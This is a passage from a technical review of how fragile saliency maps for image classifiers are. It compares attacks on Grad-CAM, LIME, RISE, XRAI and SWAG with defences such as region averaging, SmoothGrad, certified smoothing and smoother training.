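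| Network | Lowest correlation found: Grad-CAM | Lowest correlation found: integrated gradients | Chance that noise is enough: Grad-CAM | Chance that noise is enough: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.004 | 0.038 | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.052 | 0.117 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-15}$ |
| VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.123 | $10^{-21}$ | $10^{-23}$ |
| DLA | 0.008 | 0.095 | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-12}$ |
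| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.233 | 0.191 | $10^{-43}$ | $10^{-17}$ |

On all four CIFAR-10 networks, Grad-CAM was easier to change than integrated gradients by both measures, even though only Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth. This is the reverse of the order we would expect if smoothness across pixels made maps stable. Huang and colleagues think integrated gradients is stable because it averages gradients over several images.

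The order reverses on ImageNet, but that result comes from only 20 photographs. The differences in the lowest correlation are also less meaningful than they look, since maps with correlations of 0.004 and 0.038 both have almost no resemblance to the original. It is sounder to conclude that, on small pictures, the search found images that almost completely changed both methods' maps. On three of the four CIFAR-10 networks, noise was less likely to disrupt Grad-CAM than to disrupt the gradient multiplied by the image.

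The ImageNet test included a mask-based method, Extremal Perturbations, which finds the area of the image that raises the class score most. It did worst of the five methods tested. The attack search lowered its correlation to 0.126, and random noise alone had roughly a 1% chance of making its map inconsistent. For the gradient multiplied by the image, the correlation fell to 0.159 and the chance was also about 1%. The test used twenty photographs, which is too few to rank these two methods, but the results give no sign that masking is an advantage.

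### LIME and its moving segments

Huang and colleagues attacked LIME by altering the image, whereas earlier attacks had altered the model. LIME divided each picture into about 40 superpixels. On handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces (CelebA), the attack reduced the correlation between LIME's maps of the original and altered images to 0.0001 or less when LIME used 200 masked copies per map. Using 500 copies didn't help, so too few samples can't fully explain the result.

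Much of the problem came from the segmentation. LIME normally computes new superpixels for the altered image, and small pixel changes were enough to move their boundaries. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the original image's superpixels.

| Dataset | Lowest correlation found: new superpixels | Lowest correlation found: original superpixels | Chance that noise is enough: new superpixels | Chance that noise is enough: original superpixels |
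|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00007 | 0.36 | 69% | $10^{-15}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 2.3% | $10^{-43}$ or less |
| CelebA | 0.00001 | 0.35 | 1.7% | $10^{-43}$ or less |

More than two thirds of random changes to a digit made LIME's map inconsistent when the superpixels were recomputed, but almost none did when the original superpixels were kept. Region averaging faces the same risk if its regions move.

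Fixing the superpixels helped far less against the deliberate search. The lowest correlation was still below 0.4 on MNIST and CelebA, and close to zero on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result shows that testing with noise alone can miss a vulnerability, since the search found a change that disrupted the map even though random changes had no measurable chance of doing so.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the fragility comes from the network's curvature, not from the explanation method. Their table suggests that this conclusion is too strong, because changing only how LIME chooses its superpixels greatly reduced the effect of noise. The conclusion is more plausible for deliberate attacks.

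### Mask-based maps under random noise

Lin and colleagues' bound for mask-based methods is proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant. A network whose output changes more slowly should therefore have more stable maps. They tested this by training networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower the Lipschitz constant.

Lin and colleagues used 100 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They tested occlusion, RISE and Shapley values on all three datasets, and LIME and Banzhaf values on MNIST only. The methods hid square patches, 4 pixels wide for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 16 pixels wide for Imagenette. Lin and colleagues then added random noise of several strengths to the images and measured how much the maps changed.

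More weight decay made the maps more stable for every method. On MNIST, the trend also appeared in the Pearson and rank correlations, which ignore the overall strength of a map. The improvement there was therefore not just a result of smaller network outputs producing fainter maps, which change less in absolute terms. Weight decay barely reduced accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but heavy weight decay made the classifier worse on Imagenette.

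Lin and colleagues checked the bound on artificial data with four input features, where they could calculate it exactly. The maps always changed by less than the bound, and the largest change grew in proportion to the Lipschitz constant, as the theory predicts.

These results are good evidence that the stability of a mask-based map depends on the network it explains, but weaker evidence that masking is robust, because the changes to the images were random. LIME with fixed superpixels shows how differently random noise and a deliberate attack can affect a map. Weight decay also stabilises gradient maps, so its benefit isn't specific to masking.

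### A mask fitted to noisy copies

The most favourable result for a mask-based method comes from Lim, Lee and Kim, in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*. Their method, RelEx, fits a single mask $m$ to many noisy copies $x_i$ of the image by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f(m \odot x_i) + \lambda_1\,\|m\|_1 + \lambda_2\,B(m).$$

The first term favours masks whose visible part supports the class in every copy. The second keeps the visible part small, and $B(m)$ penalises masks that leave evidence for the class in the hidden part. RelEx scores single pixels and has no term that keeps neighbouring values similar, so any protection it offers must come from something else, most obviously the noisy copies.

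Lim and colleagues tried the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues and of Dombrowski and colleagues on RelEx, and neither succeeded on any image. They don't analyse why, but suspect that the changes to the images were too small. The attacks may instead have been unsuited to RelEx, which finds its mask by a search, as MASK does. Zhang and colleagues found it infeasible to attack MASK by simply following the derivative of the map, but their two-level attack succeeded on 98% of images. If the attacks on RelEx failed for a similar technical reason, their failure is weak evidence that its maps are stable.

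Lim and colleagues had no images altered to attack RelEx itself, so they used images altered to attack other methods. They masked each altered image with its own map and checked whether the network classified what was left as the original class. It did so almost every time with RelEx maps, compared with about 83% of the time for Grad-CAM and 60% for RTS.

The score is less impressive than it seems, because RelEx optimises its mask for whatever class it is given. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues took 400 CIFAR-10 pictures of one class and used RelEx to make a mask for each of the ten classes. The network's score for the requested class was close to 1 every time. They interpret this as RelEx finding relevant evidence wherever it exists, but it is unlikely that every picture contains good evidence for all ten classes. A mask that can set each pixel separately may itself be acting as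 an adversarial pattern, the effect that led Petsiuk and colleagues to use coarse masks for RISE.

RelEx had no clear advantage in the direct comparison of maps, which is more relevant to fragility. The rank correlation between its maps before and after an attack was similar to that of the other methods. Without the noisy copies, RelEx did worse under ordinary adversarial attacks than every other method, including the plain gradient. So masking alone gave no protection in this test, but averaging over nearby images helped.

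### Locating an attack, and the case of RISE

LIME did better in a different kind of test. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (Göpfert et al., 2019) confined ordinary class-changing attacks to segments of the image and checked which explanation methods pointed to the altered segments. LIME located them better than gradient maps did. This is useful because a map that highlights the altered area correctly explains the wrong prediction. But the design suits a method that scores whole segments, and the attacks were designed only to change the class, not the map.

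The evidence that RISE resists attacks is weaker than its reputation suggests. Petsiuk and colleagues tested no attack on it, Lin and colleagues tested it only with random noise, and the bound is too loose to rule out a successful attack on an ordinary network.

An adaptive attack on RISE would be simpler to set up than the one on MASK. RISE draws its masks independently of the image, so there is no inner search, and an attacker needs only the first derivative of each masked output. With 8,000 masks, each step of the attack would take 8,000 backward passes, though a random sample of a few hundred might give a good enough direction. The user's copy of RISE would draw different masks, so the attacker would have to shift the average over all masks instead of exploiting a particular set. This could make RISE considerably harder to attack than a single optimised mask, but the added robustness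 would come from averaging over many masked images and would remain even if the masks were unsmoothed random noise.

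## Stability experiments on region-averaged maps

RISE runs the network thousands of times to average out the effect of individual masks. Region averaging starts from a single pixel-level map, so it usually takes much less computation, and there is good evidence that it makes maps more stable. But most of that evidence comes from comparing two networks' maps for the same image, whereas an explanation attack changes the image and keeps the network fixed.

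### How the methods make their regions

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, build a map in three steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image six times, with settings that give finer or coarser regions. XRAI drops regions smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels, so that each one includes the edges around it.
2. Integrated gradients scores every pixel against a black baseline and a white one. With a black baseline alone, a black pixel always scores zero, so the middle of a black beetle would get no saliency however much it mattered.
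3. Starting with an empty mask $M$, XRAI repeatedly adds the region $s$ with the highest density, meaning the total score $A_i$ of its new pixels divided by their number:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i.$$

The order in which the regions enter the mask is their ranking.

Because its regions overlap, XRAI can enlarge a change in the map, unlike a simple projection. Take three pixels with scores 0.200, 0.500 and 0.201, and the regions {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The densities are 0.350 and 0.3505, so XRAI adds {2, 3} first and pixel 1 last. If pixel 1's score rises by 0.002, the density of {1, 2} becomes 0.351, and pixel 3 comes last instead. A real image has far more regions, which may soften such swaps, but the algorithm does not rule them out.

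SWAG, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, is simpler. It computes a guided-backpropagation map, takes the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and averages the result over about 300 superpixels. The superpixels come from SLIC, which clusters pixels that are close in both colour and position. Hartley and colleagues also let the gradient influence the regions, by measuring the distance between a pixel and a cluster's centre as

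$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2},$$

where $d_c$, $d_s$ and $d_g$ are the differences in colour, position and gradient score, and each $w$ sets how much its term counts. Another version drops colour altogether. These variants give an attacker an extra opening, because anyone who can redraw the guided-backpropagation map, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, changes both the scores and the borders of the regions.

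Gong and colleagues compute superpixel gradients by averaging the plain gradient in the same way, but they keep the sign of each score. The same averaging works on integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

Boubekki and colleagues compute their regions, called neuro-activated superpixels, from the classifier's own activations. They enlarge the activation maps from several layers to a common size, so that each pixel has a list of activations from every chosen layer, and scale the values so that layers with many channels don't dominate. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the pixels into a few groups, often five or ten, and each connected patch of a group is a superpixel. In a picture of a monkey, the white tail gets its own superpixel but belongs to the same group as the white fur on the back. Any saliency map can then be averaged over these superpixels.

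### Two networks and one image

Gong and colleagues wanted maps that depend less on chance differences in training. For example, someone using a classifier to learn which features of an eye scan indicate anaemia needs a map that would look much the same if another team had trained the network.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared ResNet-18 networks trained on separate subsets of the training images, and also networks that differed in their random initial weights. The ImageNet experiment compared two pretrained versions of EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, from different software packages. Each comparison measured the structural similarity between the two networks' maps for the same test images. The similarity was fairly low for almost every pixel-level method, and averaging over superpixels raised it substantially.

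A second test on CIFAR-10 measured how much an image's map depended on whether the image had been in the training set, using networks trained on five overlapping portions of the data. Averaging improved this score too. Some improvement was likely from the start, because the test uses Euclidean distance, and averaging two maps over the same regions can't increase the distance between them unless the maps are rescaled afterwards.

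Structural similarity has its own bias because it compares two maps window by window. If a window lies inside one superpixel, both maps are flat there and match perfectly in contrast and pattern, whatever their scores. This probably explains little of the gain on CIFAR-10, where each of the 100 superpixels covers only about ten of the 1,024 pixels. Averaging two unrelated maps over the same superpixels and measuring how similar they become would be a more direct check.

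Superpixel gradients were also more stable than LIME, XRAI and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each channel by the class score it produces when used as a mask. Gong and colleagues suggest this is because superpixel regions stay fixed, while the other methods form regions at random or during the computation. Small superpixels made the maps much more similar with little drawback, but very large ones made them less similar again. A plausible reason is that scores of opposite sign cancel over a large region and leave little besides noise.

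Kapishnikov and colleagues argue for regions with a simulation that also varies the function while keeping the image fixed. Their images have two pixels, and the classifier's score is 1 when both have intensity 127. At the other points of a coarse grid, the score takes random values of at most 0.5, with smooth interpolation in between. Moving either pixel away from 127 sharply lowers the score, so both matter. Yet for some of these random functions, integrated gradients gave one of the pixels an attribution of about zero, although the combined attribution of the two pixels was always 1.

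That total is steady because the two pixels make up the entire image, and an image's scores must add up to the model's output on the image minus its output on the baseline. An explanation attack can move saliency from one region to another without changing this total.

### Training randomness and chosen changes

Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the maps of two trained networks, and $x'$ for the altered copy of an image $x$. Gong and colleagues measured the size of

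$$h_2(x) - h_1(x),$$

and an explanation attack tries to enlarge

$$h_1(x') - h_1(x).$$

Variation between training runs can be zero when sensitivity to small image changes is large, and vice versa. If every training run produced the function $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, all the networks would have the same map for any given image, but a tiny change to the image could still flip that map from one pixel to the other. Conversely, two linear classifiers with very different weights have very different maps, but changing the image alters neither map.

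The formal guarantee has the same limit. Gong and colleagues call a method $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes its map by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over training runs, even for the image whose map changes most. They prove that averaging never makes this $\varepsilon$ larger. This does not cover adversarial changes to an image, because the definition compares networks trained with and without the replacement on the same image and places no limit on how much the map changes from one image to another.

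Averaging can also help far less against an attacker than against random variation. Suppose the difference between two networks' maps is an equal mixture of 101 orthogonal patterns, of which 100 average to zero inside every superpixel and one is constant inside each superpixel. Averaging then shrinks the difference to $1/\sqrt{101}$ of its length, or about a tenth. But an attacker who can produce any of the 101 patterns equally easily would do best to choose the constant one, which averaging leaves unchanged.

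Grad-CAM compared well with other methods on one kind of stability but not on the other. Gong and colleagues cite experiments by Woerl and colleagues in which Grad-CAM depended less on a network's initial weights than other gradient-based methods did, and they suggest its low resolution may be the reason. But under Huang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 images, Grad-CAM was easier to disrupt than integrated gradients.

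SLIC and similar algorithms use only the image, so two networks given the same image share the same superpixels, and their region-averaged maps have the same borders. An attack changes the image, so it may move the borders. Comparing two networks therefore leaves out the change caused by moving borders, which the projection identity can't limit.

### What averaging does to accuracy

A stable map is of little use if it no longer reflects what the network does. Gong and colleagues tested whether the maps still do on 200 ImageNet photographs. The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with the highest-scoring. A good map makes the class probability fall quickly, so a lower test score is better. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a higher score is better. The table gives both test scores in per cent, with the same number of groups for superpixels,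 squares and random groups.

| Averaged over | Gradient: deletion | Gradient: insertion | Integrated gradients: deletion | Integrated gradients: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single pixels) | 14.0 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 60.5 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 | 13.4 | 64.4 |
| Square patches | 21.4 | 58.0 | 18.5 | 61.8 |
| Random groups of pixels | 23.0 | 42.9 | 21.2 | 49.3 |

Superpixels did not worsen the gradient's results on the deletion or insertion test. For integrated gradients, they made the deletion results slightly worse and the insertion results better. A third test hides random parts of the image and compares the fall in probability with the scores of the hidden pixels. Superpixels changed the result of this test by at most 1.2 percentage points.

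An attacker can't move the borders of square patches. The tradeoff is roughly that square patches do much worse than single pixels on deletion, although they do better on insertion.

Hartley and colleagues found that how SWAG compares with guided backpropagation, the pixel-level map it averages, depends heavily on the test. They used ordinary deletion and a stricter version that retrains the network after each round of deletions. Retraining lets the network adapt to images with missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy more likely reflects lost information. Lower scores are better in both tests, and all the networks are ResNet-50s.

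| Method | Deletion, ImageNet | Retraining, birds | Retraining, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.074 | 0.231 | 0.435 |
| SWAG, regions from the image | 0.119 | 0.173 | 0.320 |
| SWAG, regions from the gradient | 0.095 | 0.179 | 0.324 |
| LIME | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.364 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.344 |

Of the five maps, the pixel-level map did best when the network stayed the same and worst after retraining. On dogs, it did worse than a map that ranks pixels by their distance from the centre of the picture (0.393). One possible reason is that deleting scattered pixels disturbs a network in ways largely unrelated to the information lost, which would raise a fine-grained map's score in the test without retraining.

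Another check suggests that averaging can't fix poor scores. When SWAG averaged the plain gradient instead of guided backpropagation, its deletion score on ResNet-50 was 0.190. Averaging the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave 0.188, and random noise gave 0.210.

Boubekki and colleagues reversed the order of deletion, hiding the least relevant parts first. They measured how well the class score held up, so higher results are better. On 1,000 images with a ResNet-18, averaging over SLIC superpixels raised the result for layer-wise relevance propagation from 25.1 to 69.3 but lowered it for integrated gradients from 47.7 to 42.1. Neuro-activated superpixels gave 61.3 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 46.9 for integrated gradients.

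They are wary of the score themselves. To find out how high it could go, they used a greedy search for the best order in which to hide the superpixels. In one picture of a bird, the search hid the bird first, and the network still recognised it from its silhouette. A map that ranked the bird as the least relevant part would therefore have scored very well.

Their localisation test is easier to interpret. It measures how often a box around the high-scoring area overlaps a hand-drawn box around a bird by at least 70%. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, with changes in percentage points.

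| Method | Without averaging | Change with SLIC | Change with neuro-activated superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9.9% | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 24.0% | −11.5 | +9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.9% | +1.1 | +21.1 |
| RISE | 5.7% | +0.1 | +7.0 |
| XRAI | 6.0% | +0.2 | +5.3 |

Across three networks and five saliency methods, averaging over SLIC regions worsened this score in 9 of 15 cases, while averaging over neuro-activated superpixels improved it in 14. The exception was relevance propagation on VGG-16, where the score fell from 44.9% to 36.7% with neuro-activated superpixels and to 22.5% with SLIC. The choice of regions can matter as much as the decision to average.

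### Can an attacker move the regions?

If different regions can halve a map's score, an attacker could disrupt a map by moving the regions alone. Huang and colleagues have shown that small pixel changes can redraw LIME's superpixels and disrupt its maps. No one appears to have tested how far such changes can move the region borders in XRAI, SWAG or superpixel gradients.

When the regions depend on colour, limiting the change to each pixel gives their borders some protection. A pixel beside a sharp edge is much closer in colour to one side than to the other, so a change of 8 levels out of 256 won't normally switch it to the other region. Borders across a smooth sky or a plain wall are easier to move.

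Neuro-activated superpixels lack this protection because they depend on the network's deeper layers, where ordinary adversarial examples work by turning tiny pixel changes into large changes. Their borders also vary when the image is unchanged, because k-means starts from random positions. When Boubekki and colleagues ran it ten times on the same picture, the borders differed slightly each time, although the runs clustered around a typical segmentation. A deterministic clustering method avoids this variation, but it takes much longer and wouldn't stop an attacker.

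### The attack evidence for XRAI

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (a different group from the one that attacked MASK) studied whether subtle changes to chest radiographs can make saliency maps misleading. Experts who tried to pick out the altered radiographs were right less than 44.8% of the time. The researchers judged saliency methods by how closely changes in the map follow changes in the prediction, and concluded that popular methods are neither sensitive nor robust enough.

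Detailed chest-radiograph results for XRAI use the same measure. The attack steered the map towards a chosen target while leaving the classifier about as accurate as before. The table shows the structural similarity of the new map to the original map and to the target, for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121.

| Map | Attack aimed at | Similarity to original map | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
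| Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| XRAI | XRAI | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| XRAI | Integrated gradients | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.76 / 0.72 |

XRAI's maps ended up as far from the originals as those of integrated gradients did, but the regions made them match the target slightly less closely. Even images made to manipulate integrated gradients' maps, without accounting for XRAI's regions, moved XRAI's map most of the way to the target.

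A dual attack also worked. On ResNet-152, it made the classifier rank almost every diseased radiograph below the healthy ones, while XRAI's maps kept a similarity of about 0.85 to the originals.

These figures are identical to two decimal places for all five diseases, so they amount to one overall result rather than five. They come without a random-noise comparison or a measurement of how similar the original and target maps were before the attack. Structural similarity also doesn't show whether the attack moved XRAI's regions or only changed their ranking. Despite these limitations, the results are strong evidence against the idea that averaging over regions removes the fragility.

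### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on SWAG, superpixel gradients or neuro-activated superpixels, or on XRAI for ordinary photographs. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI for accuracy and localisation, Hartley and colleagues tested SWAG for accuracy, localisation and speed, and Gong and colleagues leave changes to the image for future work.

A fairly simple experiment would attack the plain and averaged maps of the same photographs, with the same limit on how much each pixel can change, and optimise each attack against the map it targets. The averaged map would use superpixels recomputed from the altered image, as it would for a user. Random noise of the same size would serve as a control, and a run with the original superpixels would separate the effect of moving borders from that of changing scores.

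SWAG would be the easiest method to test first. Hartley and colleagues needed 0.18 seconds per map for SWAG and 30.6 seconds for XRAI, both with a ResNet-50 on one graphics card. At those speeds, an attack of 1,000 steps would need about three minutes to compute SWAG maps and eight and a half hours to compute XRAI maps. The segmentation has no useful derivative, but an attacker could hold the superpixels fixed for a few dozen steps and then redraw them. The attack on MASK similarly restarted at intervals from a full run of MASK's own search.

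In Gong and colleagues' ImageNet tests, 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels worked well, or about 25 to 50 pixels per superpixel in a 224 by 224 image. If every pixel is within 5 pixels of its superpixel's centre, averaging the absolute scores can reduce any shift in their centre of mass by at most 10 pixels.

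## Intervention experiments: smoothing the explanation or the network

Region averaging smooths a finished map across neighbouring pixels. A defender can instead average the maps of slightly different versions of the image, or train a network whose gradient changes more slowly as the image changes. If roughness across pixels causes the fragility, smoothing across pixels should protect a map best. If steep changes between similar images cause it, the other two defences should work even when the scores of neighbouring pixels still differ sharply. Experiments that apply one kind of smoothing and then repeat the attack come closest to testing what causes the fragility.

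### Averaging over nearby images

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel. For the two-pixel classifier $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, every noisy copy has the gradient (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a pixel's average score is the probability that it is the brighter one in a noisy copy. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the image (0.501, 0.500) gets the map (0.503, 0.497), and (0.500, 0.501) gets the mirror image of it. The map now changes about 5.6 times as much as the image, instead of 1,000 times.

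The same kind of limit holds for any network whose gradient is never longer than $L$. Averaging over normal noise keeps the ratio below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{L}{\sigma} \approx 0.8\,\frac{L}{\sigma},$$

however abruptly the gradient itself jumps. The positions of the pixels don't matter, and neighbouring scores don't have to agree. For the image (0.9, 0.1), SmoothGrad still gives the map (1, 0), whereas averaging over the two pixels would give (0.5, 0.5).

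Dombrowski and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation. They compute the map on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces every ReLU, and leave the original network unchanged for prediction. A softplus sharpness $\beta$ of about 1 worked well in practice. Their curvature theorem motivates this choice, since its bound shrinks as $\beta$ decreases.

For a network with a single unit, $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w, x\rangle)$, they prove that softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad do the same thing. The gradient is $w$ when the unit is active and zero otherwise, so averaging over noise gives $w$ times the probability that the unit is active. If the noise has the density

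$$p_\beta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta\varepsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\varepsilon/2})^2},$$

this probability follows exactly the S-shaped curve that is the slope of softplus, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(x - \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x),$$

where $g_\beta$ is the same unit with softplus in place of ReLU. The density is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ is like adding more noise. The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks, although the two methods produce similar-looking maps there.

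When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered $\beta$ on their manipulated images, the original map reappeared for all the explanation methods they had attacked. Increasing SmoothGrad's noise had the same effect. This was an easy test because the attacks had targeted unsmoothed maps. They then optimised attacks directly against the smoothed maps. Both kinds of smoothed map were about equally robust, and substantially more robust than unsmoothed ones. Softplus smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

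This adaptive attack is good evidence that steep changes between images cause much of the fragility, but smoothing doesn't make a map safe. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), a different group from the one that studied superpixel gradients, found in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* that even weak attacks changed an ordinarily trained network's SmoothGrad maps. They used a version of the top-k attack, which may be easier to carry out than an attack that copies a whole target map.

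Softplus smoothing can also reduce a network's accuracy. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function. The maps then hardly responded to attack, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level for their ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the original network for predictions, but their map then describes the smoothed network, which may decide differently. How much the two networks differ depends on $\beta$, so the smoothed network's accuracy need not fall to 10% at the setting they recommend.

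### Guarantees for averaged maps

Even an adaptive attack can fail because the attacker didn't search well enough. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, by Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), offers a guarantee against every attack up to a given length. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, sets the highest-scoring pixels in each noisy copy (for example, the top 10%) to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages these scores across the copies. A pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it ranks near the top.

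Let $\bar{h}_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th highest of these averages, $\rho$ the Euclidean length of the attack and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar{h}_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar{h}_{[2K-i]},$$

then at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$. The reason is that moving the image by $\rho$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\rho$, which can shift a score by at most $\rho/\sigma$ on the scale of $\Phi^{-1}$. In the worst case one score falls by that much while another rises, hence the factor of 2. If fewer than $i$ pixels survived, one of the original top $i$ would have dropped below a pixel that used to rank $2K - i$ or lower, and the inequality rules that out.

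With $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, for example, a pixel with a score of 0.90 is certain to stay above any pixel that scored 0.75 or less. Levine and colleagues used this value of $\rho$ on ImageNet, with intensities from 0 to 1 and $K$ equal to 20% of the scores. Changing all 150,528 values of a standard image by 8 levels out of 256, the limit in Ghorbani and colleagues' main examples, moves the image by about 12, which is 400 times as far as this $\rho$ allows. The guarantee does not cover attacks of that length.

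A practical difficulty is that the exact averages are unknown. Estimating all $n$ of them from $q$ noisy copies, with confidence $p$, requires a safety margin of

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

on each side. With 50 copies and 95% confidence, $c$ is 0.395, so two scores must differ by at least 0.79 before the theorem guarantees anything about their order. Levine and colleagues use 8,192 copies, which reduces $c$ to 0.031 but requires 8,192 gradient maps for one explanation.

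Even with that many copies, ordinary SmoothGrad gave almost no guarantee when each map was scaled to a maximum of 1. A few extreme scores probably set the scale and leave the rest bunched near zero. Cutting off the top 1% of scores was enough to produce useful guarantees, which fits this explanation. The user loses detail, however, because the final map records how often a pixel ranks near the top but not by how much.

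*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), extends the idea to individual pixels and to any explanation method. It labels a pixel important if the pixel is among the top $K$ per cent in more than 75% of the noisy copies, and unimportant if it is outside the top $K$ per cent in more than 75% of them. Otherwise it gives no label. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the labels hold for every attack up to length

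$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.10.$$

On a 0-to-1 intensity scale this is again about a hundredth of the length of a full 8-level attack.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs and 100 noisy copies of each. For ResNet-18 maps that score input pixels, RISE had the most guaranteed labels at every radius, and layer-wise relevance propagation came second. The gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image had almost none.

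This ranking doesn't follow spatial smoothness. Layer-wise relevance propagation did far better than the other pixel-level methods. Occlusion hides compact patches and RISE does roughly the same, but occlusion did much worse. Anani and colleagues attribute the difference to random masking, and the most obvious difference between the two methods is that RISE averages over thousands of random masks.

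Another result from Anani and colleagues does favour coarse maps. Every method got more guaranteed labels when they computed the map at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged it. The lower resolution may not be the only reason, because the features in that layer may also react less to noise. The gradient and guided backpropagation got some of the highest shares of guaranteed labels there by producing nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers placed four photographs in a two-by-two grid, these maps located the photograph of the right class no better than chance.

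A high share of guaranteed labels can also be uninformative when $K$ is small. If a map were pure noise, each pixel would fall outside the top 10% in nine copies out of ten, so with enough copies the method would label every pixel unimportant. At $K = 50$ this can't happen, because each pixel would fall in the top half only half the time.

RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation located the right photograph almost perfectly at $K = 10$, and deleting the pixels they labelled important lowered the network's confidence fastest, so such an artefact doesn't explain their results. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where Anani and colleagues didn't test relevance propagation, RISE had the best balance of robustness and localisation. But RISE takes a lot of computing time. With the 4,000 to 8,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used, explaining 100 noisy copies of one image would take 400,000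 to 800,000 runs of the network.

### Training a smoother network

Changing how the network learns avoids the mismatch between the network that makes the predictions and the one the saliency map describes. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several such changes by training a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette.

Adversarial training, the best-known method, trains the network on images altered to raise its error. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that keep the error low even if the weights change slightly. A gradient penalty directly discourages large input gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose training with a high learning rate, which means updating the weights in large steps.

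Their attack searches for the small image change that most alters the direction of the gradient map, with a slight penalty for changing the network's output. In the table, sensitivity is the distance between the maps before and after the attack, each scaled to length 1, so 0 means the direction is unchanged and 2 means it is completely reversed.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 / ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 / ViT-B/16 | Extra work per training step |
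|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% / 67% | 0.61 / 0.11 | None |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% / 63% | 0.10 / 0.07 | None |
| Smooth activation swapped in after training | 10% / 59% | 0.00 / 0.06 | None |
| Gradient penalty | 84% / 74% | 0.11 / 0.08 | Second derivatives; about 4 times slower |
| Adversarial training | 78% / 68% | 0.21 / 0.08 | One more forward and backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% / 66% | 0.30 / 0.10 | One more forward and backward pass |
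| High learning rate | 83% / 73% | 0.10 / 0.07 | None |

On ResNet-50, the high learning rate reduced the turn in the map from roughly 35 degrees to 6 and raised accuracy by six percentage points. None of these training methods requires neighbouring pixels to have similar scores. The ordinary network's sensitivity varied a lot between images (mean 0.61, standard deviation 0.5), so some of its maps were already fairly stable.

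The transformer had less room to improve, since its maps turned by only about 6 degrees after ordinary training and 4 after training with the high rate. Using a single high rate for the whole network made training unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used a rate ten times higher in the body of the network than in its final classification layer.

Larger learning rates rule out minima where the error curves sharply. For a single weight $\theta$ with error $a\theta^2/2$, where $a$ is the curvature, each training step of size $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta a$, so the weight settles at the minimum only if $a < 2/\eta$.

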